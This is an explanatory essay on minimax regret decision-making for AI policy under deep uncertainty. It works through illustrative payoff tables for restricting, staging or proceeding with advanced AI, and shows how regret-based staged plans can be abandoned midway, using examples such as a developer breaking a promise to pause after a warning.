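# Wait-and-learn options and dynamic inconsistency in regret-based AI strategy

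## Minimax regret, option menus and staged strategies

Minimax regret is a rule from decision theory for choosing between strategies when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the future. For each strategy, the planner works out the furthest it could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, then picks the strategy whose worst shortfall is smallest. The rule has appeal for anyone who must decide how tightly to restrict advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before knowing whether it will prove dangerous.

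Governments and companies seldom have to decide their whole AI strategy at once. They can take a limited step now, watch how the technology develops, and go further if the evidence is worrying. Adding a staged plan like this to the menu of options usually lowers the maximum regret. But a planner who reaches a later step and recalculates the regrets may no longer want to take it.

### Why some analysts do without probabilities

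The standard method in decision theory is to give each possible future a probability, weight each strategy's payoffs by those probabilities, and choose the strategy with the highest average. For advanced AI, estimates of these probabilities differ widely. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. An audience at a Harvard event later gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Part of the gap between the surveys arose because the Harvard audience was self-selected and AI had progressed for more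 than two years in between.

Forecasts of timing differ too, even among people who read the same evidence. In late 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. The group drew on a report by the evaluator METR about how fast research was accelerating at Anthropic, an AI company. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had earlier endorsed most of METR's findings but still thought the forecast unlikely to come true. Tadepalli argued that METR's evidence concerns how far AI can automate AI research. People with long timelines usually base their doubts on a separate question, whether such automation would lead to expert performance in every other field.

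Track records give a reason to prefer some forecasters to others on the pace of AI progress, but they help much less with the odds of a catastrophe, which nobody has a record of predicting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

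*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), found the same problem with forecasts of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Nobody can grade these forecasts because they concern a one-time event that has not happened. The forecasts also depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Even people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that differences between experts made up roughly half of the variation in their panel's forecasts,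 and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half.

Analysts call this *deep uncertainty*, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines as a situation where the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the models or the values. All three apply to AI policy. The surveys show disagreement over probabilities. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagree over the model of how automated research turns into general ability. On values, Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) warns that under such conditions advice based on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

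Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of personal belief, object that a planner can and should always assign probabilities. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, consider it essential that decision theory also serve people who feel unable to form credible probabilities, but they do not claim that logic requires anyone to give up probabilities. In an earlier paper, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they grant that decision theory does not rank one decision rule as more intelligent than another, so planners have to choose a rule before they choose a strategy.

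### The rule and a small example

Minimax regret needs a list of possible futures, a list of strategies, and a payoff for each combination of the two. A *state* is one way the world might turn out, fixed but unknown when the planner chooses. The *option menu* is the set of strategies under comparison. The *benchmark* is the best payoff that any option on the menu achieves in a given state, and *regret* is the shortfall from it. So the regret of option f in state s equals the best payoff on the menu in s minus the payoff of f in s. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, give the formula, which in slightly simpler notation, with M for the menu and u for the payoff, reads:

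regret(f, s) = max { u(g, s) : g in M } − u(f, s)

An option's *maximum regret* is its largest regret across all states. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret here is a quantity rather than an emotion.

Suppose a government must either restrict advanced AI now or let it proceed, and the AI will prove either dangerous or benign. The payoffs in the table are illustrative, and higher is better.

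| Option | Payoff if dangerous | Payoff if benign | Regret if dangerous | Regret if benign | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 80 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Proceed | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Benchmark | 80 | 100 | | | |

If AI proves dangerous, restriction was the best choice and proceeding falls 80 short of it. If AI proves benign, proceeding was best and restriction falls 60 short. The maximum regret is therefore 60 for restriction and 80 for proceeding, so restriction is the minimax regret choice.

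If p is the probability of danger, restriction has an expected payoff of 80p + 40(1 − p) and proceeding has an expected payoff of 100(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 3/7, or about 43%. A planner who puts p at 50%, the figure Irving gives for the far worse event of everyone dying, should restrict (60 against 50). A planner who puts it at 5%, the median in the survey of researchers, should proceed (95 against 42). On these payoffs, their disagreement about p determines which option each should choose, while minimax regret gives them an answer without their having to resolve it.

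The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951, in a review of a book by Abraham Wald, as Dominitz and Manski recount. He defended it mainly for groups whose members must act together despite holding different beliefs. In the table, a member certain that AI is benign thinks restriction makes the group 60 worse off than proceeding would, while a member certain that AI is dangerous thinks proceeding makes it 80 worse off than restriction would. The rule recommends restriction because that minimizes the largest loss any member sees. It ignores probabilities, so it would recommend restriction even if every member put the chance of danger at one in a thousand. Ignoring a probability is hard to justify when the parties agree on it.

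Wald's own rule, maximin, picks the option with the best worst-case payoff, whereas minimax regret picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best achievable payoff is smallest. In the table both rules pick restriction, whose worst payoff is 40 against 0 for proceeding, but this agreement is partly a coincidence of the payoffs. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) says that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in certain special cases. If the payoff of restriction in the benign state were 10 instead of 40, its maximum regret would rise to 90. Minimax regret would then favour proceeding, while maximin would still favour restriction, whose worst payoff of 10 would still exceed 0.

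Since a single state can fix an option's maximum regret, the choice of option can depend heavily on which states the planner lists. Dominitz and Manski find the usual all-or-nothing listing too rigid. They propose giving each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1 and multiplying the regrets in that state by it. If the dangerous state in the table had a degree of 0.5, the regret of proceeding would count as 40 instead of 80, and the rule would switch to proceeding, as it would for any degree below 0.75. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1, so a planner can change one without adjusting the others. Someone still has to choose the degrees, and the parties who could not agree on a probability may well not agree on a degree either.

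The menu of options matters just as much, because it sets the benchmarks. Suppose there is a third option, an all-out race to build the technology, which pays −50 if AI is dangerous and 140 if it is benign. This raises the benchmark in the benign state from 100 to 140. Maximum regret is now 100 for restriction, 80 for proceeding and 130 for the race, so minimax regret switches from restriction to proceeding because of an option it does not recommend. Maximin's recommendation would not change. Some people regard this dependence on the menu as a plain defect in minimax regret. At the least, it means that a maximum regret cannot be interpreted without knowing which options were compared.

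Planners can also use probabilities for some uncertainties but not others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret to climate policy, using 100 model structures built from the published literature. The method takes expected values over uncertain parameters but treats the model structures as deeply uncertain, and selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them.

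### Plans as single options

A row of the table can hold a plan as well as a simple act like "restrict now" or "proceed". Halpern and Leung treat a plan as an instruction for every situation that the planner might reach. In any one state, a plan follows a single path to one outcome, so it has one payoff there, like any other option. For example, the plan "restrict lightly, test new systems for two years, then tighten the rules if the tests find dangerous abilities and lift them if not" contains several actions and two possible endings, but it counts as one option because it specifies what to do after each observation.

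A plan must prescribe the same action in any two situations that the planner cannot tell apart. The rule "tighten if the tests come out badly" meets this condition, but "tighten if AI is dangerous" does not, because nobody will observe the danger directly. If tests sometimes miss a danger, two states are too few. The planner has to separate dangerous AI that the tests catch from dangerous AI that they miss, because the plan will lead to different outcomes in each case.

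A *staged strategy* is a plan that fixes a first step now and makes later steps depend on what the planner observes. A *signpost* is an indicator the planner monitors to see whether the plan needs to change, and a *trigger* is the signpost value at which a prepared action should start. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, takes an example from planning for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The signpost is the emissions of the fleet serving the airport, the trigger is an increase of more than 10%, and the prepared action is to raise landing fees for environmentally unfriendly planes. Adding monitoring and prepared responses to a basic policy creates a new option on the menu. Helgeson observes that decision theorists have largely neglected the question of where options come from. This omission is serious for minimax regret because the rule is so sensitive to which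 options are on the menu.

Proposals for AI take a similar approach. Sarma and colleagues at RAND suggest watching for AI systems that can complete multiweek software projects on their own, and for the point at which AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Either development would prompt planners to revise the assumptions behind their longer-timeline scenarios, rather than set off a prepared action. The team is wary of automatic "trip wires" because people dispute what a threshold means when AI crosses it, and because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Their triggers therefore lead to a review in which planners can reconsider their strategy.

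*Dynamic consistency* is the property that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best at each later stage it reaches. Halpern and Leung note that planners who maximise expected utility and update their probabilities in the standard way have this property automatically. Planners who minimise maximum regret may not. By the time of the review they may have ruled out some states, and their own earlier steps will have closed off some of the options. Ruling out a state doesn't change the regrets in the other states, but that state may be the one that set an option's maximum regret. Closing off an option can lower the benchmarks and therefore the regrets. Either change can alter the ranking of the remaining options. The planner may then drop a plan that is still available and that looked best at the start, even though nothing has happened that the plan did not provide for.

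This difficulty is a practical one for laws and company commitments that come in stages. Much of the value of a promise to tighten the rules at some threshold depends on the tightening, which other people may have to carry out years later. If they will not do it, the plan was chosen for the low maximum regret of a course of action that nobody was going to follow. The question is whether people who review such a plan later would still choose to follow it.

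## How a staged option lowers maximum regret

Assume for now that whoever is in charge will carry out every step of a plan. We can then add a staged plan to the table of regrets as a third row, alongside restricting now and proceeding. Under this plan, the government prepares the legal powers and inspectors that a restriction would need, monitors a signpost, and restricts AI if the signpost reaches its trigger. Suppose the plan's payoff is 65 if AI is dangerous and 85 if it is benign.

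| Option | Payoff if dangerous | Payoff if benign | Regret if dangerous | Regret if benign | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 80 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Proceed | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Prepare, monitor, restrict at the trigger | 65 | 85 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Benchmark | 80 | 100 | | | |

With hindsight, the staged plan is never the best choice, because some harm happens before the restriction if AI is dangerous, and the preparation and monitoring are wasted if AI is benign. But its regret is only 15 in either case, so adding it to the menu lowers the smallest maximum regret from 60 to 15.

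A planner who assigns probabilities and maximizes expected payoff would not always choose the staged plan. If p is the probability of danger, the staged plan has an expected payoff of 65p + 85(1 − p). This is higher than the expected payoff of restriction when p is below 75%, and higher than that of proceeding when p is above about 19%. A planner who puts p at 50% would switch from restriction to the staged plan (75 against 60). A planner who puts p at 5% would still proceed (95 against 84).

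### When the benchmarks stay put

Unlike the all-out race, the staged plan does not change the other options' regrets, because its payoffs of 65 and 85 are below the respective benchmarks of 80 and 100.

If AI is dangerous, the single path that the staged plan follows might be "prepare, monitor, restrict in year three". If AI is benign, it is "prepare, monitor, never restrict". A government could also adopt either path as a fixed plan and stick to it whatever the signpost showed. Suppose both fixed plans are already on the menu. The staged plan then earns, in each state, exactly what one of the fixed plans earns there, and the benchmark is already at least that high. If M is the menu, π the staged plan, and q(s) the fixed plan with the same steps that π takes in state s, then for every state s:

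u(π, s) = u(q(s), s) ≤ max { u(g, s) : g in M }

So the benchmarks stay the same, and every old option keeps its maximum regret. The planner now chooses the lowest maximum regret from the old options plus one new one, so the result cannot be higher than before. The same holds for any number of staged plans, as long as payoffs depend only on the state and the steps taken.

The staged plan does better than the fixed plans because it restricts AI only if AI turns out to be dangerous. Suppose "prepare, then restrict in year three regardless" yields 65 if AI is dangerous and 45 if it is benign, while "prepare, never restrict" yields 5 and 85. Their maximum regrets are 55 and 75. The staged plan yields 65 if AI is dangerous, as the first plan does, and 85 if it is benign, as the second does.

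Staging can also create paths that no fixed plan contains. A rule that regulators write after three years of testing may be better targeted than anything they could write today. If this raised the staged plan's payoff under danger from 65 to 95, the benchmark there would rise from 80 to 95. In that state, restriction's regret would rise from 0 to 15 and proceeding's from 80 to 95. The staged plan would still have the lowest maximum regret, at 15, but the guarantee would no longer apply. A different staged plan might pay 150 if AI is dangerous and 10 if it is benign. Its own maximum regret would be 90, and by raising the benchmark it would increase restriction's maximum regret from 60 to 70. Restriction would remain the minimax regret choice with the same payoffs as before, but the smallest maximum regret among the options would be higher.

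### Danger that comes too fast

The staged plan's low regret depends on the signpost giving warning in time. The dangerous state can be split into slow danger, where the warning comes early enough to act on, and fast danger, where it comes too late. Restricting now yields 80 in both cases, and proceeding yields 0. The staged plan still yields 65 under slow danger, but only 10 under fast danger.

| Option | Payoffs: slow, fast, benign | Regrets: slow, fast, benign | Maximum regret |
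|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 80, 80, 40 | 0, 0, 60 | 60 |
| Proceed | 0, 0, 100 | 80, 80, 0 | 80 |
| Prepare, monitor, restrict at the trigger | 65, 10, 85 | 15, 70, 15 | 70 |

The staged plan's maximum regret is now 70, so restriction is again the better choice, with 60. The staged plan's regret under fast danger is 80 minus its payoff there, so that payoff must be more than 20 to bring the regret below 60. Improving the plan in other cases would not help. Its maximum regret would still be 70 even if its payoff under slow danger were the full 80. A government that wants to keep the staged plan therefore has to improve its response to fast danger, for example with emergency powers that take effect within days.

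Minimax regret gives fast danger this much influence no matter how unlikely it is. A planner who puts the chance of benign AI at 50%, slow danger at 40% and fast danger at 10% would expect payoffs of 69.5 from the staged plan, 60 from restriction and 50 from proceeding, and so choose the staged plan. People who disagree about staged AI policy may therefore be disagreeing about whether fast danger is plausible enough to include as a possible state.

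### Delay, irreversible steps and unreliable signals

In the example, delay leads to a loss of 15 under slow danger and 70 under fast danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a condition for when pausing AI development is worthwhile. Researchers improve safety during the pause, but existing systems remain hazardous. The pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe exactly when it removes more future hazard than people face while the pause lasts.

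The same model covers postponing the pause, which is roughly what a staged plan does. Postponing can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and if what researchers learn early would have gone out of date. But it leaves the earlier period unprotected, and the pause then takes place with more dangerous systems around. If research is equally productive throughout and all of its results carry over to later models, pausing to learn first is best. Uncertainty about AI is therefore not enough to justify waiting. A defender of waiting needs evidence that early safety research is unproductive or soon obsolete.

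Irreversible steps can undermine a staged plan because a trigger is useful only if the action it sets off still works. If a government cannot withdraw AI systems once they are in wide use, a late restriction recovers little, and the staged plan's 65 under slow danger falls towards the 10 of the fast case. In the model of *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn about a technology both by advancing it and by letting time pass. Advancing is risky because they cannot undo it, while waiting delays the benefits. Restraint now preserves the option to halt later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous.

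*Technology Speed Limits* nevertheless judges that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught researchers a great deal. This is a fair point about one path through one state, but it is weak evidence about fast danger, because a danger that gives no warning would have looked the same so far.

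Restraint creates a further problem if it stops the learning. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that when regulators learn about harms only from real-world use, this generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner. Economic Policy's summary of the argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives job losses as an example of a harm that is hard to assess without deployment. It also notes that the argument is weaker if nobody can undo the deployment, since regulators could then do little with what they learned. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious result. In their model, society learns about the risks over time, and the best path is to adopt slowly at first and faster later.

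If information about AI comes from using it, a staged plan that begins by holding AI back may never produce the information it depends on. Limited use is a compromise. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, distinguishes waiting from running a pilot. A firm that waits can watch AI improve but learns nothing about how it would work in its own organisation. A pilot teaches the firm this at limited cost and leaves the larger decision open. However, ending a pilot in one firm is easier than reversing the release of a dangerous model, so the comparison suits harms like job losses better than catastrophes.

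The staged plan also depends on how accurate the tests are. This example leaves out fast danger and assumes that the tests can err. After a false alarm, the government restricts benign AI in year three, which yields 45, so its regret is 55. After a missed danger, it prepares but never restricts, which yields 5, so its regret is 75. A planner who lists both errors as possible states can tolerate the false alarm, because 55 is less than restriction's regret of 60, but must reject the staged plan because the missed danger raises its maximum regret to 75.

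The answer changes if the planner knows how often the tests miss and averages over the misses. With a miss rate of m, the staged plan's expected payoff under slow danger is 65 − 60m, so its regret is 15 + 60m. This stays below 60 as long as m is under 75%, so even a test that caught only one danger in three would be good enough. With the same test, the plan would lose its lead if the planner treated a miss as a separate state instead of a known risk. It is hard to see where a credible miss rate would come from for tests of dangers that nobody has yet observed.

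### The option value of waiting

In environmental economics, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) developed a measure of what planners gain by keeping a choice open, such as whether to clear wild land. A government cannot get a forest back after clearing it, but if it waits, it can still clear the forest once it knows more about what the forest is worth.

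Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the calculation for two periods. Suppose the government has left the forest standing in the first period, and write K for the benefit of keeping it in the second and C for the benefit of clearing it. With E for the expected value, the option value is:

E[ max(K, C) ] − max( E[K], E[C] )

The first term is the government's expected payoff if it learns the benefits before choosing, and the second is its expected payoff if it has to choose based on the average benefits. The difference is never negative, because a government that learns the benefits first can still make the choice that looked best on average.

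*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives an example of a government deciding over two periods whether to keep or clear a forest. Keeping the forest throughout yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for the first period and then clearing it yields 140. The formula gives an option value of 40 when the forest has a 50% chance of proving valuable, but only 18 at 10% and 8 at 90%, because information is worth little to a government that is already nearly sure.

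Minimax regret uses the same payoffs but ignores the probabilities. If clearing at once is excluded, keeping the forest for good has a maximum regret of 80, and clearing it in the second period has a maximum regret of 180. Waiting to learn whether the forest is valuable before choosing has a maximum regret of 0. This reduction from 80 to 0 is the same whether the forest is almost certainly valuable or almost certainly not.

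A large fall in maximum regret can justify a government spending more on monitoring than any single set of probabilities would support. If finding out the true state cost 79, the wait-and-see plan would have a regret of 79 in both states, and a planner using minimax regret would still choose it over keeping the forest permanently. A planner who maximises expected payoff would never pay more than about 55 in this example, whatever the probabilities, and would usually pay much less. People who trust nobody's probabilities about AI may accept the extra spending, but others can reasonably object to it.

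Waiting can be the wrong choice even when the option value is positive. In the OECD's account, clearing the forest at once is still right if it pays more than waiting and then choosing well. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) shows that Fisher's environmental option value differs from the one Dixit and Pindyck developed for business investment, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. The environmental version measures the value of learning if the planner preserves the forest, while the investment version measures the net value of preserving it, given that the planner will learn. An argument for restraint on AI needs the net value, because we would learn something valuable during a period of restraint on almost any technology.

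The OECD adds two cautions that apply to AI. The first is that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. The second is that in climate policy, both acting and waiting cause irreversible losses, because money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and warming that occurs during a delay can no longer be prevented. Restricting AI early could likewise permanently forfeit years of benefits, while waiting could mean that restrictions come after an irreversible release.

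*Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a warning from earlier work that a decision in stages is not automatically an option in this sense. The planner needs a credible right to act later, a real decision to make at that point, and a limit on what can go wrong in the meantime. The staged AI plan fails the last condition if fast danger is possible.

### Adaptive and fixed strategies for the climate

In *When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits*, Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes (1996) compared a staged climate strategy with two fixed ones. They ran linked climate and economic models over a wide range of futures, including some with large or abrupt climate change and some with breakthroughs that made cutting emissions radically cheaper.

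The first fixed policy, Do-a-Little, made no cuts in the near term. The second, Emissions-Stabilization, returned global emissions to about their 1990 level and held them there until the middle of the 21st century. The adaptive strategy started with smaller cuts than Emissions-Stabilization. It could later cut emissions as fast as that policy, or faster, if climate damage rose or the cost of cutting emissions fell quickly enough. The team scored each strategy by the present value of its costs and benefits.

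Each fixed policy did well in the futures that matched its assumptions and could fail severely in the others. The adaptive strategy avoided the large errors by correcting its course. *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* (Lempert and Schlesinger, 2000) reports that it did significantly better on average than either fixed policy unless predictions of the future were highly accurate, "on the order of 95%". That figure comes from expected payoffs under many sets of probabilities, so it is not a minimax regret result, although Lempert and Schlesinger relate their approach to Savage's rule. The confidence needed to reject staging depends on the payoffs, so the 95% figure does not carry over to AI. In the two-state example, being 75% sure of danger or about 81% sure that AI is benign was enough to reject staging.

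The 1996 team rightly called the adaptive strategy's success "no surprise". The simulated planners always switched when the rule required it, but real governments might not. The strategy also relied on observing climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions as they changed. Some AI harms, such as job losses, may build up in a similar way. For a danger that appears suddenly, the fast-danger table is a better guide than the climate result.

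Later work by the same group examined how natural swings in the climate can hide a harmful trend until it is too late, or cause a false alarm. Lempert and Schlesinger report that adaptive strategies stayed robust in most cases, even with quite large swings. They also found that planners could compensate for their choice of early cuts by changing how sure they had to be of a damage trend before responding. The best rate of early cuts depended heavily on what people expected of the future, while the best strength of response to cheaper technology depended on it least. If AI policy worked the same way, parties who cannot agree on how strict to be today might find it easier to agree on some of their later responses, but establishing that would take a model of AI policy.

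*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* compares only fixed emissions paths, with no staged option. The minimax regret choice reaches full decarbonisation by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the path with the highest expected welfare when all the models count equally. Minimax regret favours early action here because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused on average about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. A staged path might have lowered the maximum regret further.

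### Preparing a second policy

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study how many different responses a planner needs to prepare. They use Markov decision processes, which model a situation that changes step by step, partly by chance and partly through the planner's actions. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The planner has a list of possible models and will learn which is true only shortly before starting. In one of their examples, a rescue team trains for several possible layouts of a disaster area, then learns the actual layout from an assessment on site. A separate policy for every layout would be ideal, but each one takes time to approve and practise. So the planner prepares a small number, k, and uses whichever suits the true model best.

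Lutz and colleagues measured regret against the best possible policy for each model. This benchmark doesn't depend on how many policies the planner prepares, so extra policies can only lower the maximum regret or leave it unchanged. In their experiments on six kinds of test problem, the largest drop always came from adding a second policy. Two policies eliminated regret entirely in a power-management problem with six possible models and in a game of crossing a frozen lake with seven possible layouts of holes. In the other problems, further policies helped, but by less and less.

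For AI, the result gives some support for preparing one serious alternative to the current policy before trying to write a response for every scenario. The support is limited because the test problems are small and artificial and, more importantly, because the planner in them learns the true model with certainty, before taking the first step and without giving anything up. A staged AI plan is a policy that learns as it goes, a kind that Lutz and colleagues exclude because a single such policy could contain several others.

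In the AI example, this assumption lowers maximum regret to 0. A government that could find out in advance whether AI was dangerous would need only two prepared policies, "restrict now" and "proceed". It would not matter how fast the danger arrived, because the government would already have restricted AI. A government that has to learn along the way has a maximum regret of 15 if the warning comes in time and 70 if it may not.

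## Why a regret-minimising plan can be abandoned midway

The staged plan keeps its maximum regret low only if the government restricts AI at the trigger. In the earlier example it would, because a reliable signpost shows by then that AI is dangerous. But officials who are still uncertain when they review a plan may recalculate the regrets and decide on something else.

Halpern and Leung give an exact condition for avoiding this. Call any possible course of events up to some point a history. Write M(h) for the plans that the planner can still carry out after history h, and C(h) for the plans among them that the planner judges best. A decision rule has no preference reversals if, for every history h and every later history h′ that continues it:

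if f is in C(h) and f is in M(h′), then f is in C(h′)

In other words, if a plan was among the best and the planner can still carry it out, it must still be among the best. A *preference reversal* is a failure of this condition. Giving up a plan because it has become impossible is not a reversal, and neither is finding that another plan is now equally good.

### Losing an option

A reversal can happen even when the planner has learned nothing. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, shows this with three options, f, g and h. The numbers below are Hayashi's, but the AI labels are added here for illustration.

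A government can impose a moratorium on advanced AI now, or it can wait. If it waits, next year it can either license developers or apply light rules. A moratorium is possible only now, perhaps because the technology will soon be too widespread to stop. Nobody will find out before next year's decision whether the risk is low or high.

| Option | Payoff if risk is low | Payoff if risk is high | Regret if low | Regret if high | Maximum regret |
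|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then license | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait, then apply light rules | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Moratorium now | −1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Benchmark | 4 | 5 | | | |

Licensing has the lowest maximum regret, so the government waits, intending to license. A year later the moratorium is no longer possible, and the officials compare the two remaining options.

| Option | Payoff if risk is low | Payoff if risk is high | Regret if low | Regret if high | Maximum regret |
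|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Apply light rules | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Benchmark | 4 | 2 | | | |

Light rules now have the lowest maximum regret, so the government drops licensing. It could still license, the payoffs haven't changed, and it has learned nothing new in the past year.

The moratorium had set the high-risk benchmark at 5. Without it the benchmark falls to 2, which lowers the high-risk regret of both remaining options by 3. The maximum regret of light rules falls from 4 to 1. Licensing's maximum falls only from 3 to 2, because it still has a regret of 2 if the risk is low. The planner's own first step has therefore reversed the ranking of these two options by removing a third, whereas in the earlier example the ranking changed because the all-out race was added.

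Planners who maximise expected payoff do not have this problem. When they compare the expected regrets of two options, the benchmark appears in both and cancels out:

E[ regret(f) ] − E[ regret(g) ] = E[ u(g) ] − E[ u(f) ]

Removing a third option therefore does not change how f compares with g. In this example, a planner who maximises expected payoff would never have chosen licensing, because light rules have the highest expected payoff if the probability of high risk is below 5/9 (about 56%), and the moratorium has the highest if it is above. Licensing appeals to a regret-minimiser as a compromise between the other two. It is no longer a compromise once the moratorium is unavailable, because it is then the strictest option left.

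Hayashi points out that the government's real choice at the start is between taking the moratorium and keeping the other two options open. It keeps them open because it wants licensing, but it ends up with light rules. The government accepted the wait on the basis of a maximum regret of 3, but light rules have a maximum regret of 4 when judged against the original menu.

A planner can abandon a regret-minimising plan without lacking resolve. In Hayashi's example, the planner has constant tastes, remembers everything and calculates correctly. More determined officials would still abandon the licensing plan if they also recalculated the regrets from the shorter menu. Resolve is the issue in a different case, from the economist Peter Hammond, which Lotito recounts in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. A person would most like to try an addictive drug and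 then stop, would next prefer never to start, and least wants to become an addict. But anyone who starts becomes addicted and then prefers to carry on, because their tastes have changed.

Halpern and Leung use the same structure to explain procrastination. A student has an exam in two days. Playing is worth p₁ to her on the first day and p₂ on the second. If the exam is hard, studying on both days earns her a bonus of g₁ for beating her classmates, and she loses g₂ if she doesn't study at all. If the exam is easy, studying makes no difference to her result.

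| Plan | Payoff if exam is easy | Payoff if exam is hard | Maximum regret on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | g₁ | p₁ + p₂ |
| Play, then study | p₁ | p₁ | g₁ − p₁ |
| Play both days | p₁ + p₂ | p₁ + p₂ − g₂ | g₁ + g₂ − p₁ − p₂ |

They assume that 2p₁ + p₂ > g₁ > p₁ + p₂ and that 2p₂ > g₂ > p₂. Because g₁ is more than p₁ + p₂, the worst case for playing and then studying is a hard exam. This plan has a lower maximum regret than studying on both days, because g₁ is less than 2p₁ + p₂, and a lower one than playing on both days, because g₂ is more than p₂. So she plays today and plans to study tomorrow.

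On the second day it is too late to study on both days, so the best she can do if the exam is hard is now p₁ instead of g₁. Studying has a maximum regret of p₂, and playing has a maximum regret of g₂ − p₂. Since g₂ is less than 2p₂, playing has the smaller maximum regret, so she plays again. The values p₁ = 3, p₂ = 2, g₁ = 6 and g₂ = 3 satisfy all the conditions, since 8 > 6 > 5 and 4 > 3 > 2. With these values, each of her payoffs is 1 higher than the government's corresponding payoff, so all the regrets are the same. Studying at once corresponds to the moratorium, and studying tomorrow corresponds to licensing next year.

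### Receiving a warning

In Hayashi's other example, information arrives while the menu is changing. The original concerns an investor deciding when to sell a stock. It could also describe an AI developer deciding when to pause, though this relabelling is again not Hayashi's. The developer can pause now, for a payoff of 0, or continue. If it continues, it will receive either reassuring signs or a warning, and can then pause or carry on to the end. A pause is final. After either kind of sign, things may still end well or badly.

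| Plan | Reassured, ends well | Reassured, ends badly | Warned, ends well | Warned, ends badly | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue throughout | 19 | 1 | 4 | −16 | 16 |
| Continue, but pause after a warning | 19 | 1 | −7 | −7 | 11 |
| Continue, but pause after reassurance | 5 | 5 | 4 | −16 | 16 |
| Continue, then pause in either case | 5 | 5 | −7 | −7 | 14 |
| Pause now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
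| Benchmark | 19 | 5 | 4 | 0 | |

The second plan has regrets of 0, 4, 11 and 7 in the four states. Its largest regret, 11, is the lowest maximum in the table, so the developer continues and promises to pause if it gets a warning. Suppose the warning comes and the developer recalculates.

| Option after the warning | Payoff if it ends well | Payoff if it ends badly | Regret if well | Regret if badly | Maximum regret |
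|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 4 | −16 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Pause | −7 | −7 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Benchmark | 4 | −7 | | | |

Continuing now has the lower maximum regret, so the developer does not pause, and it breaks its promise in the very situation the promise was meant for. If the signs had been reassuring, the developer would have kept to its plan, but the promise would not have required it to pause. Anyone who relied on the promise, such as a regulator who chose not to impose a pause, would have got the "continue throughout" plan, whose maximum regret was 16 at the start.

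By the time the developer recalculates, the warning has ruled out the two reassured states, and it is too late to have paused at the beginning. Changing one of these at a time shows which matters. If the developer has the warning but still compares its options with "pause now", the benchmark for a bad ending stays at 0 instead of falling to −7. The maximum regret is then 16 for continuing and 11 for pausing, so the developer pauses as planned.

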